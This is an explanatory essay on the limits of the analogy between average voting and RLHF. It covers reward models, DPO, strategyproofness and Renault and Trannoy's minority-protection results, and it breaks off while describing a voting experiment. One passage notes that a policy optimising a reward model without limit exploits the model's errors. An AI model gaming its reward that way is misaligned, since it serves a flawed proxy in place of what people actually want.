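# Limits of the voting analogy for shaping a shared AI policy

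## How do many people's ratings shape one AI model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind people chose. The raters may disagree, for instance about how bluntly a chatbot should give advice or when it should refuse a request. The company still combines their judgements to train one model, and everyone who uses it gets the resulting behaviour.

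A model's *policy* is its way of behaving, defined as the probability of each answer it might give to each prompt. A *shared policy* is the policy of one model that serves many people who disagree about how it should behave. A *rater* is anyone whose feedback developers use in training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A *label* is one recorded judgement, usually a choice of the better of two answers, or a thumbs up or down.

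RLHF combines many people's preferences into one model, so researchers have turned to voting theory. In that theory, if a group adopts the average of everyone's votes, a minority can keep some influence over the outcome even when everyone exaggerates. Whether anything similar holds for RLHF depends on how training turns people's labels into behaviour.

### One comparison, followed through training

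Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for their work. The model, already trained to follow instructions, writes a blunt answer and a diplomatic one, and a rater picks the blunt one. Some interfaces let raters show how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that developers have reduced even an eight-step scale to a binary signal before training on it.

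Raters cannot judge every answer the model will ever give. Developers therefore use the labels to fit a *reward model*, usually a copy of the same language model altered to output a single score for any answer, including answers no rater has seen. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores and choices hang together, which Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, write as

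$$p(a \succ a') = \frac{\exp(r(a))}{\exp(r(a)) + \exp(r(a'))}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two answers, each taken together with its prompt, $r(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, and $p(a \succ a')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $a'$. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when $a$ scores 1 higher than $a'$, and about 88% when $a$ scores 2 higher.

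To fit the scores, the developer searches for the values that would have made the raters' recorded choices most probable. If 60 of 100 raters chose the blunt answer over the diplomatic one, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. One more label for the diplomatic answer would shrink the gap to about 0.38, so a single rater does have a kind of vote, though a small one.

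RLHF methods assume that people's choices reflect one true reward function, apart from noise (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). The calculation therefore treats the 40 people who preferred diplomacy exactly as if they had chosen it by mistake.

In the last step, developers train the policy to write answers that score well. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its scores without limit will find and exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting behaviour. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that strikes the best balance:

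$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer. The starting model gives that answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, and the trained model gives it with probability $\pi^*(y|x)$. The reward model's score for the answer is $r(x,y)$, and $Z(x)$ is a scaling number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The smaller the penalty strength β, the further training can move the model from its starting behaviour to increase the reward.

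In the example, suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and the score gap is 0.41. With β at 1, the trained model gives the blunt answer 60% of the time, the same share as among the raters. With the same labels but β at 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, so the model gives the blunt answer 98% of the time. Real training only approximates the formula, but the choice of β clearly affects whether the trained model still reflects minority preferences.

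Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that rearranges the formula above so that the policy's own probabilities express the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Two answers to the same prompt have the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Developers can then train the policy directly on the labels. The paper reported results similar to or better than existing RLHF algorithms, but left open how the two approaches compare on prompts unlike the training data.

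### Why the process resembles an election

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. It deals with situations roughly like this one, in which people with conflicting preferences submit something like ballots, a procedure combines them, and the result applies to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues describe the standard pipeline, when its data come from diverse people, as "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

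Preference training resembles a voting rule called the Borda count, in which voters rank all the alternatives and each alternative earns a point for every other one that a voter places below it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned decision rules, report that the objectives used in preference training often amount to this rule, even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains the link for DPO, which favours the answers that would win most often against a random alternative from the starting model. That win rate is a Borda score weighted by how common each alternative is. The chapter adds that the match is exact only if developers draw the compared pairs from the starting model and the Bradley–Terry assumption is correct. Annotation projects that oversample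 long or controversial answers, or give different pairs to different groups of raters, change the implicit rule, much as election officials would if they decided which candidates each voter could compare.

Voting theory also has terms for describing people who try to steer the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. Those numbers are the raters' *ideal points*, the outcomes they most want. Their preferences are *single-peaked* if each rater likes an outcome less the further it is from their ideal point in either direction.

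Under an *average voting rule*, each voter names a number within fixed bounds and the group adopts the mean, which may weight some votes more than others. In this example, honest reports give a mean of 5. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 3, the mean drops to 4, which is closer to the 3 that rater wants. This is *strategic voting*, which means casting a vote that differs from one's true preference to get a better result. A vote pushed to the edge of the scale is called an *extreme report*.

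The other two raters can offset the first rater's exaggeration by exaggerating too. If each reports 9, the mean is 6, which is exactly what they want. The first rater wants a lower mean but is already reporting the lowest possible rating. No one can now gain by changing only their own vote, so this set of votes is a *Nash equilibrium*.

Under a median rule, which picks the middle report once all are in order, the result is 6 whether the first rater reports 3 or 0. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, and the median rule is strategyproof as long as preferences are single-peaked. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, without some restriction on what people may prefer, every reasonable rule for choosing among three or more alternatives sometimes lets some voter gain by voting dishonestly. The median's resistance to misreporting also has a drawback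 for the minority, since in this example no report by the first rater could change the outcome.

### Where training departs from an election

Dai and Fleisig find that elections and RLHF differ at nearly every stage. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, while in RLHF an alternative is a prompt together with an answer, and the possible prompts and answers are endless. Voting theory usually assumes that each voter can rank every candidate, but a rater sees only a small sample of answers, often to prompts that developers picked by hand, and only a few raters see any given answer. The raters also may not represent the population that will use the model.

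An election picks one or a few winners, whereas preference training produces a reward model, a function that can score any answer. Dai and Fleisig liken this to an imagined election that measures the merit of every current candidate and anyone who might ever stand. So developers judge a reward model by how well it predicts preferences about new answers, while voting theorists judge a voting rule by general principles, such as respect for unanimous preferences, or by how much welfare its choices lose.

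Dai and Fleisig describe each answer as a list of features and each rater as a list of weights on those features, so that the labels people give can be connected to answers they never saw. Each label gives information about the rater's weights. Someone who picks a blunt answer about a colleague may therefore also shift the score of blunt answers about medicine, whereas a ballot for a candidate has no such effect. In their view, RLHF research has focused almost exclusively on this kind of generalisation and has neglected how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. That neglect is reasonable only if raters do not disagree in ways that matter, and Dai and Fleisig cite evidence that disagreement is widespread.

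They call strategyproofness, or resistance to strategic behaviour, "a less pressing concern" when there are very many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. They add that even in the simpler task of sorting items into two classes, around 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change a learned model's output substantially in work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are perhaps more common problems.

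This claim is plausible for one dishonest rater among thousands but less convincing for groups. A minority large enough to worry about could easily make up 10% of the raters, and people with similar preferences may exaggerate in the same direction without coordinating. Conitzer and colleagues treat strategic feedback as a real problem. They accept that raters have less reason to manipulate when they know little about the voting rule or each other, but doubt that developers can count on raters staying uninformed.

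Later work has given the concern a formal shape. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training procedure strategyproof if, for every labeler $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat{\pi}(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\right] \geq \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i}))\right]$$

$J_i$ measures how much labeler $i$ values the trained policy $\hat{\pi}$. $D_i^*$ is the set of labels this person gives when following their true preferences, $\tilde{D}_i$ is the set they give when following pretended ones, and $D_{-i}$ is everybody else's labels, whatever they are. The definition uses an expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, because labels are partly random. In a weaker version, a labeler can gain from misreporting, but only up to some small amount ε.

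Whether a rule is strategyproof is a separate question from whether it protects minorities. The median is strategyproof but left the lone rater with nothing, while the hopeful result about averaging concerns a rule that gives people a reason to exaggerate.

### How far human labels shape current models

This matters because human labels still affect AI models, though developers now use them alongside more training methods than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The RLHF Book now describes RLHF as one part of *post-training*, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Other parts include training on example answers and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, in which a program verifies, say, a mathematical result. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that preference labels are used mainly for questions with no right answer to check, such as which poem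 is better or which tone is kinder. A minority is arguably most likely to differ from everyone else on those questions.

Even there, a model can supply the label instead of a person. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the values they should have. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. People are still involved, though. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it aimed post-training at the constitution's values and that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

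OpenAI's documents show a similar mixture. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, as possible training data, subject to users' privacy settings. It also lists synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models and material that vendors and experienced professionals created. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of this is ratings. Its safety overview of the same model describes alignment improvements that range from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

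Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected the data. The voting analogy applies only to the part of a shared policy that raters' labels determine. The people who draft a model's constitution may influence the model more than thousands of raters do, and counting labels more fairly would not change that influence.

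The *minority-protection argument* offers a case for optimism about the part of the policy that labels determine. It holds that, under stated conditions, average voting with strategic voters gives a minority a better outcome than majority voting would. For example, if three voters have ideal points of 0, 10 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, none of them has room to exaggerate, and the average is about 6.7. A majority vote would settle on 10 regardless of how the first voter voted. It remains a question whether a minority of raters keeps some influence over the shared policy when raters exaggerate in their labels, as a minority can under average voting.

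## How can averaging protect a minority when everyone exaggerates?

The minority-protection argument comes from research on public spending. Suppose a community has to divide its school budget between Arabic and Hebrew schools, and each resident cares about only one kind. Majority voting gives the whole budget to the larger group's schools, so the smaller group pays taxes for schools it does not use. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, asked whether averaging everyone's votes would help the minority, given that people would exaggerate.

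### The voting game

The decision is a single number $y$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of the budget that goes to one kind of school. Voter $i$ has an ideal point $b_i$ and single-peaked preferences. Each voter also has a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. They may be equal, or they may reflect something like each person's share of the taxes. All voters simultaneously name a number $s_i$ between 0 and a cap $c$, which is at most 1, and the outcome is the weighted average:

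$$y = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

To choose a vote, voter $i$ only needs to know what the others' votes add up to. Call that weighted sum $S_{-i}$. It is the outcome that would result if voter $i$ voted 0. The best vote is then

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b_i < S_{-i} \\[4pt] \dfrac{b_i - S_{-i}}{w_i} & \text{if } S_{-i} \le b_i \le S_{-i} + w_i c \\[4pt] c & \text{if } b_i > S_{-i} + w_i c \end{cases}$$

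If the other votes already push the outcome past voter $i$'s ideal point, voter $i$'s best vote is 0. If even a vote of $c$ would leave the outcome too low, the best vote is $c$. Otherwise, voter $i$ can choose a vote that brings the outcome exactly to the ideal point, as the two raters in the earlier example did when they reported 9 to get a 6. In a large population, each vote has so little weight that hardly anyone can do this, so nearly everyone votes 0 or $c$.

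Suppose all voters have equal weight and the cap is 1. A 30% minority wants 0.9 and the other 70% want 0.1. Majority voting gives 0.10. If everyone voted honestly, averaging would give 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. But the majority wants a lower result, so it votes 0, and the minority wants a higher one, so it votes 1. The average becomes 0.30. The majority still wants 0.1, but it cannot vote below 0. The outcome is slightly worse for the minority than if everyone had voted honestly, but it is three times as high as under majority voting.

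### Where the votes settle

In any Nash equilibrium of this game, everyone who wants a higher outcome votes $c$ and everyone who wants a lower one votes 0. To find the outcome, rank the voters from the highest ideal point to the lowest, and let $W_i$ be the combined weight of the first $i$ voters. If those voters name $c$ and everyone else names 0, the outcome is $cW_i$. Go down the ranking, adding one voter at a time, until the next voter in line no longer wants the outcome to rise. The last voter added is

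$$i^* = \min\{i : cW_i \geq b_{i+1}\}$$

with $b_{n+1}$ set to 0 in case the search reaches the last of the $n$ voters. The equilibrium outcome is

$$y^* = \min\{b_{i^*},\, cW_{i^*}\}$$

Renault and Trannoy illustrate this with four equally weighted voters who want 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and no cap below 1. The voter who wants 0.8 can bring the outcome to 0.25, and the voter who wants 0.6 then raises it to 0.5. The voter who wants 0.4 has no reason to raise it further, so it stays there. The minimum in the formula covers cases where a full vote from voter $i^*$ would move the outcome past that voter's ideal point.

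There is only one equilibrium outcome. At a higher outcome, fewer people would want a further rise and vote $c$, which would lower the average, but a higher outcome requires a higher average. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, note that no coalition can change its votes to benefit all its members, a result they credit to Bilodeau. Anyone who wants a higher outcome is already voting as high as is useful, and anyone who wants a lower one is already voting as low as is useful.

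Under averaging, votes converge to an equilibrium from any starting point if voters keep switching to their best responses to one another's votes. In *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) prove this for a family of rules that includes averaging.

The outcome can also be written as a median, provided the cap is no lower than the lowest ideal point:

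$$y^* = \text{med}(b_1, \dots, b_n,\, cW_1, \dots, cW_{n-1})$$

With ten equally weighted voters and a cap of 1, the extra numbers are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Adding them to the ten votes gives a list of nineteen entries. If three voters want 0.9 and seven want 0.1, the sorted list begins with eight entries of 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. The tenth entry is the median, so the outcome is 0.3, as before.

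This form connects averaging to strategyproof rules. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a median rule stays strategyproof when the organiser adds fixed extra votes, known as *phantom voters*. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls the version with evenly spaced phantoms the *uniform phantom mechanism*. With equal weights and no cap below 1, strategic voters under the average rule reach the same outcome as honest voters under this median rule. An organiser who wanted to avoid exaggeration could therefore ask for honest numbers and compute this median directly.

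According to *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021), Freeman and colleagues proved that this is the only strategyproof rule of its kind that treats voters alike, responds continuously to their votes and is proportional. Proportional here means that if everyone wants either 0 or 1, the outcome equals the share who want 1. The guarantee is looser for less polarised groups. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) shows that if $s$ of the $n$ voters want the same outcome, the actual outcome is at most $(n-s)/n$ away from it. The outcome is therefore within 0.7 of what a united 30% minority wants, but for a 5% minority the limit is 0.95, which is hardly any protection.

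For a large population with equal weights, there is a simpler formula. Let $F(y)$ be the share of voters whose ideal points are at or below $y$. Then $1 - F(y)$ is the share who want more than $y$, all of whom vote $c$, so

$$y^* = c\,(1 - F(y^*))$$

The left side rises with the outcome and the right side falls, so they meet once. If ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the outcome is 0.5 with a cap of 1 and one third with a cap of 0.5. The formula assumes that ideal points are spread out enough that no large share of people holds the same position. In that case almost nobody casts an intermediate vote, so Renault and Trannoy argue that allowing only votes of 0 or 1 would make little difference in a large population.

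### When the minority gains

Renault and Trannoy define a minority as a group of voters whose ideal points all lie on one side of the median ideal point. The median is the majority outcome because, with single-peaked preferences, it beats any alternative in a majority vote. Suppose the minority wants a higher number than the majority. Switching to average voting *protects* the minority if the new outcome is at least as high as the majority outcome but no higher than the ideal point of the minority's median member.

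The upper limit is there for political reasons. An outcome that went too far might please only the minority's most extreme members. Renault and Trannoy are concerned with unrest and secession, which are less likely to gain support if most of the minority benefits from the change.

They give a condition that is enough to guarantee strict protection, meaning that the outcome moves above the majority outcome:

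$$\text{med}(b_1,\dots,b_n) < cW_m < \text{med}(b_1,\dots,b_m)$$

The minority is the first $m$ voters in the ranking, and $W_m$ is their combined weight. With a cap of 1, $W_m$ must lie between the majority outcome and the minority's median ideal point. In the worked example, the minority's weight of 0.3 lies between the majority outcome of 0.1 and the minority's median ideal point of 0.9.

The outcome must be above the majority outcome. If it were not, every minority member would want more and vote $c$, and their votes alone would bring the outcome to at least $cW_m$, which is above the majority outcome. The outcome also cannot exceed the minority's median ideal point. Only minority members want an outcome that high, so nobody else would vote above 0, and the total could not exceed $cW_m$.

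Changing the numbers in the worked example shows how much depends on this condition. All four cases below have equal weights and a cap of 1.

| Minority's share | Minority wants | Majority wants | Majority voting | Honest averaging | Strategic averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.515 | 0.35 |
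| 30% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A 5% minority can lift the outcome only to 0.05 on its own. The majority wants 0.1, so it can cast votes that average about 0.05 and get exactly what it wants. Exaggeration therefore wipes out the gain the minority would have had from honest averaging.

A 30% minority has the same problem if the majority wants 0.35. The minority's votes bring the outcome to 0.30, and the majority adds just enough to reach 0.35. In both cases the majority can still adjust its votes to offset whatever the minority does. The minority gains only when the majority has reached the end of the scale and would like to go further.

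Exaggeration helps the minority in the last row. A group that wants 0.6 can overstate its wishes by 0.4, while the majority can understate its own by only 0.1. More generally, let $W$ be the minority's share, $a$ the outcome it wants and $d$ the outcome the majority wants. If $W$ lies between $d$ and $a$, the strategic outcome is simply $W$, and it differs from the honest average by

$$W(1-a) - (1-W)d$$

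The first term is how much the minority can add by exaggerating, and the second is how much the majority can take away. In the first row of the table these are 0.03 and 0.07, so the minority loses 0.04 when everyone exaggerates. In the last row they are 0.12 and 0.07, so the minority gains 0.05. The case for averaging therefore depends on the majority running out of ways to exaggerate, not on exaggeration being good for minorities.

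A minority can also gain without meeting the condition if others push in the same direction. Suppose 5% of voters want 0.9, 20% want 0.5 and 75% want 0.1. The 5% are too few to move the outcome above 0.1 alone, but the 20% also vote 1, so the outcome is 0.25.

Averaging can also leave a minority worse off than majority voting, as Renault and Trannoy acknowledge. If 20% of voters want 0.9, 35% want 0.7 and 45% want 0.1, majority voting gives 0.7. Under strategic averaging, the 55% who want a high outcome vote 1 and the rest vote 0, so the outcome is 0.55, which is worse for the 20% minority. With equal weights and no cap below 1, averaging never makes the outcome more extreme than majority voting does, and it often moves the outcome closer to the middle of the scale. That helps a minority only if it wants the outcome to move in that direction.

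### Caps and floors on votes

A cap on votes keeps a strong minority from moving the outcome too far. Suppose 23% of voters want 0.9, 25% want 0.15, and the remaining 52% want 0.05. The minority is the 48% who want more than 0.05, and its median member wants 0.15. Without a cap below 1, the 23% vote 1 and everyone else votes 0, so the outcome is 0.23, which is too high for most of the minority. With a cap of 0.3, the whole minority votes 0.3 and the outcome is 0.144, close to what its median member wants.

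Any cap between about 0.10 and 0.31 would satisfy the protection condition here. But a cap rules out some outcomes regardless of what people want. If everyone came to want 0.9, a cap of 0.3 would still hold the outcome at 0.3.

A minimum allowed vote, or floor, can help a minority that is too small to benefit from averaging alone. If the 5% minority wants 0.9 and everyone else wants 0.1, a floor of 0.08 means the majority's votes contribute 0.076 and the minority's 0.05, for an outcome of 0.126. Any floor above about 0.053 gives the minority some gain. Under majority voting, the floor would have to exceed 0.1, because the majority would otherwise still get its preferred outcome. Renault and Trannoy prove that averaging needs a lower floor than majority voting whenever the minority's weight is no greater than the majority outcome.

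The majority would have to agree to such a floor in advance, much as it might accept limits on its power in a constitution. Whoever sets the floor also needs to know roughly how large the minority is and what each group wants, and the right level changes as those things change.

Renault and Trannoy apply the theory to a 1992 dispute over the European Union's structural funds, which pay for development in poorer regions. The five countries that stood to gain from more spending held 31 of the 76 votes in the Council, or about 41%. If votes could range from 0 to 1% of the EU's GDP, average voting would have set the funds at about 0.41% of GDP. The governments settled on about 0.4%. Renault and Trannoy suggest that averaging may resemble the compromises politicians reach by bargaining. The match is weak evidence, because they found no clear basis for choosing the upper limit. A limit of 2% could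 have doubled the result if the five countries wanted that much.

### How far exaggeration can move the result

The 2011 paper compares the strategic outcome with the average of voters' true ideal points, which is the result that honest averaging would give. If that average is $\mu$, then in a large population

$$1 - \sqrt{1-\mu} \;\leq\; y^* \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mu}$$

The upper bound holds because, in equilibrium, the people who want at least $y^*$ have a combined weight of about $y^*$. Even if everyone else wanted 0, those people would bring the average ideal point $\mu$ to at least $y^* \times y^*$, so $y^* \le \sqrt{\mu}$. The same reasoning applied to the other end of the scale gives the lower bound.

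When voters' ideal points average 0.5, the outcome of strategic voting must lie between about 0.29 and 0.71, so it can differ from the honest average by at most about 0.21. Renault and Trannoy give 0.21 as the largest possible effect of strategic voting, but their own bounds allow slightly more at other averages. For example, if half the voters want 0 and half want 0.5, honest averaging gives 0.25. Strategic averaging gives 0.50, a difference of 0.25, because the voters who want 0.5 can all vote 1 while the others cannot vote below 0.

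This example also shows that people near the middle of the scale have the most room to exaggerate. Someone who wants 0 can only vote honestly, which limits their power to respond.

Majority voting can produce outcomes further from the average ideal point than strategic averaging can. When the average is 0.5, the median can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, for instance when 51% of voters want 0 and nearly everyone else wants 1. When the average is between 0.25 and 0.75, the range of possible outcomes under strategic averaging lies within the range for majority voting. Nearer the ends of the scale, neither range contains the other.

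Even within that middle range, averaging does not always come closer than majority voting to the average ideal point. Renault and Trannoy describe a population in which 60% of voters have ideal points spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% all want 0.4. The average ideal point is 0.28. Majority voting gives about 0.33, while averaging with strategic voters gives 0.40.

These bounds limit how far the outcome can move from the average, but they do not guarantee a minority anything. When the majority wants 0.35, exaggeration moves the outcome by only 0.165, well within the bounds, yet that removes the minority's entire gain.

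### Tax schemes that average people's choices

Several countries let taxpayers decide where part of their taxes goes. Renault and Trannoy point out that this is a weighted average vote when the money has two possible uses. Each person's vote is the fraction of their own contribution that they assign to one use, and their weight is their share of all contributions.

French employers pay a tax of 0.09% of their payroll and can direct it to schools, universities and training programmes. In 2024, nearly 700,000 employers directed €378 million, or 76% of the total (Kayser, *Le solde de la taxe d'apprentissage en 2024*, 2026). They choose on a state platform, and the latest round was set for May to October 2026 (SOLTéA, *Campagne 2026*, 2026). The votes can be graded, since employers may divide their contribution among institutions by percentage or amount (Université de Rennes, *Campagne Solde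 de la taxe d'apprentissage*, 2026).

Firms typically choose a single institution, especially if they are small, which Renault and Trannoy see as consistent with their prediction of extreme votes. But firms may have simpler reasons, such as saving effort or supporting a nearby school. Kayser finds that employers in every region send the largest share of their money to institutions in that region.

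Spain's scheme has a cap and offers less detailed choices. Taxpayers can tick a box to send 0.7% of their income tax to the Catholic Church, to social causes, or to both, so people who pay more tax have more influence. In the 2024 tax year, 10.1% of returns chose only the Church, but those returns accounted for 15.4% of the tax, according to Agencia Tributaria's *The evolution of the allocation to the Catholic Church for social purposes*. Portugal has a similar scheme for 1% of income tax, under Portal das Finanças' *Lei 42/2024* (2024).

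Weighting votes by tax paid can fail to protect a minority. If a minority makes up 30% of voters but pays only 8% of the tax, its weight is 0.08, so it gains nothing from averaging when the majority already wants 0.1. Renault and Trannoy discuss school taxes in Ontario, where households could direct their property taxes to Catholic or public schools. They suggest that because Catholics were poorer than average, a majority vote might have served them better, although this was unlikely if the majority wanted to give Catholic schools almost nothing.

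Italy shows how much can depend on people who do not vote. It sets aside 0.8% of income tax for religious bodies and state projects. When taxpayers make no choice, the law divides the money in proportion to the choices others made (Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati, *Ripartizione della quota dell'otto per mille dell'IRPEF per il 2024*, 2025). Only about 41% of taxpayers had made a choice for the money paid out in 2024. The Catholic Church received about 69% of the funds, although fewer than 29% of all taxpayers had chosen it (Il Sole 24 Ore, *The 8 per thousand is worth one billion*, 2024).

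These schemes show that governments can run something close to an average vote on a large scale, but not how much minorities gain from it, because no country has held a majority vote on the same question for comparison.

### What the argument takes for granted

The minority-protection argument relies on five features of the vote, and the training of an AI model may lack any of them.

Voters know the rule and can tell whether the likely outcome is too high or too low for them, and which vote would move it towards their ideal point. They do not need to know each other's preferences. *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) proves that the outcome in a large population is about the same without that knowledge. People may still exaggerate less than the theory predicts. In a 2010 experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, results fell between the outcomes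 expected from honest and from strategic voting.

The outcome also moves in proportion to the votes. If a voter with a weight of 1% raises their vote by 0.5, the outcome rises by 0.005, regardless of how others vote. A minority's extreme votes therefore add up to a predictable amount of influence.

Ballots are graded, so people can state how much of something they want, and they are also bounded. The bounds protect the minority more than the grading does, because they stop the majority from cancelling out the minority's votes. Suppose the scale in the first worked example ran from −0.5 to 1.5 while everyone's ideal points stayed the same. The minority would vote 1.5, the majority would vote −0.5, and the average would be 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10. The majority would get exactly what it wanted, and the minority would lose its protection. A public budget has natural limits, since no school can receive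 less than zero or more than the whole budget, but the limits of a rating scale are chosen by its designer.

The basic model of average voting covers a single vote on one dimension. Renault and Trannoy also consider a case in which people first choose the size of a budget by majority vote and then divide it by average voting. The majority expects to lose some control over how the money is divided, so it may approve a smaller budget. In one version of their model, a 30% minority wants 90% of the money and the majority wants to give it 10%. Switching the second stage from majority voting to averaging cuts the budget from 0.25 to 0.16 units. The minority's share of the budget triples, but the amount it receives only roughly doubles, from 0.025 to 0.048.

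Finally, someone puts the average into effect. If votes on the school budget average 0.30, the minority's schools receive 30% of the money. RLHF has no such step. In the earlier example, 40% of raters preferred the diplomatic answer, but the model trained with β at 0.1 gave it only about 2% of the time.

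## Can raters tell which label serves them?

A voter under the average rule has to know which way they want the outcome to move and which vote will move it that way. In a budget vote, the second is obvious. A rater who prefers a blunt answer about a difficult colleague cannot be nearly as sure how one more label will affect a chatbot's general manner. These two gaps in knowledge weaken the minority-protection argument to very different degrees.

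### Not knowing what other people want

Renault and Trannoy proved that a large population reaches about the same outcome even when voters do not know each other's preferences. In this Bayesian version of the game, voters know their own ideal point, the rule, all the weights, and how likely every other voter is to hold any given position.

Every voter then follows a plan with two cut-off points. Someone whose ideal point lies below the lower cut-off votes 0, and someone above the upper cut-off votes 1. In between, people name intermediate numbers. As the group grows, the two cut-offs move together until nearly everyone votes at an extreme, as in the basic game. The outcome approaches the solution of

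$$\tilde{y} = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - F_i(\tilde{y}))$$

Here $F_i(y)$ is the probability that voter $i$'s ideal point is at or below $y$, so the right side is the expected weight of the voters who want more than $\tilde{y}$. If all voters have the same weight and the same probabilities, this is the formula for fully informed voters in a large population with no cap below 1.

The two versions agree because chance differences even out in large groups. If each voter has a 30% chance of wanting 0.9 and a 70% chance of wanting 0.1, the share of ten voters who want 0.9 typically differs from 30% by about 14 percentage points. Among 10,000 voters, the difference is typically less than half a point, so someone who knows only the odds can predict the outcome almost as well as someone who has seen all the votes. Renault and Trannoy conclude that their results on minorities do not depend on what voters know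 about each other's tastes. They conjecture that hiding the weights would make no difference either.

The proof assumes that voters estimate the odds correctly, but errors matter little for a minority far from the majority. Someone who wants 0.9 should vote 1 whether they expect an outcome of 0.2 or 0.6. Misjudging the group mostly misleads people whose ideal points are close to the outcome, and a small shift harms them least.

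### Not knowing what a vote does

Now suppose that people know which way they want the outcome to move but are unsure which vote moves it that way. Each person casts an extreme vote and picks the helpful extreme with probability $q$. If a share $W$ of the voters wants a higher outcome and everyone else wants a lower one, the average in a large group with equal weights is

$$y = qW + (1-q)(1-W) = (1-q) + (2q-1)W$$

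When $q$ is 1, the outcome equals $W$, as in the standard game. When $q$ is 0.8, a 30% minority gets 0.38 instead of 0.30, but only because errors pull the result towards the middle of the scale. The minority has less influence than in the standard game, because ten extra percentage points of voters on its side would raise the outcome by six points instead of ten. When $q$ is 0.5, the outcome is 0.5 regardless of what voters want. When $q$ is below 0.5, each group pushes the outcome away from its own goal.

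In RLHF, the model's starting behaviour is the equivalent of the middle of the scale. If raters labelled at random, the score gaps between answers would shrink towards zero, and training would leave the model behaving roughly as the developer had set it up. A minority might like or dislike that behaviour, but its labels would not have affected the result.

This kind of ignorance also removes the reason to exaggerate. A rater who thinks both labels are equally likely to help has no best response in the sense the voting game requires. Without one, there is no basis for predicting that everyone moves to the extremes, and the equilibrium formula depends on that prediction.

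### Laboratory votes where the rule is known

Experiments on average voting show how well people find their best vote when they know the rule. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) assigned participants preferences about the quantity of a public good and tested whether they voted accordingly or manipulated their votes. Later authors describe the findings differently. Renault and Trannoy report no strong misrepresentation and an outcome between the honest and the strategic one, while Puppe and Rollmann cite the experiment as evidence that people vote at the extremes when their best vote is easy to identify. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a mixture of honest and extreme votes would give an intermediate average. But they suggest quite different answers to how many people exaggerate, and later experiments are more informative about that.

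*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) describes an experiment that made the task about as transparent as possible. It put 135 students at the University of Cyprus into groups of five, which were reshuffled every round for up to 80 rounds. Each group chose a number from 1 to 100, and each member earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the one they had been assigned. Everyone could see the others' assigned numbers. During the roughly 20 seconds of voting, the screen also showed the current votes, the outcome they would produce and what each person would earn.

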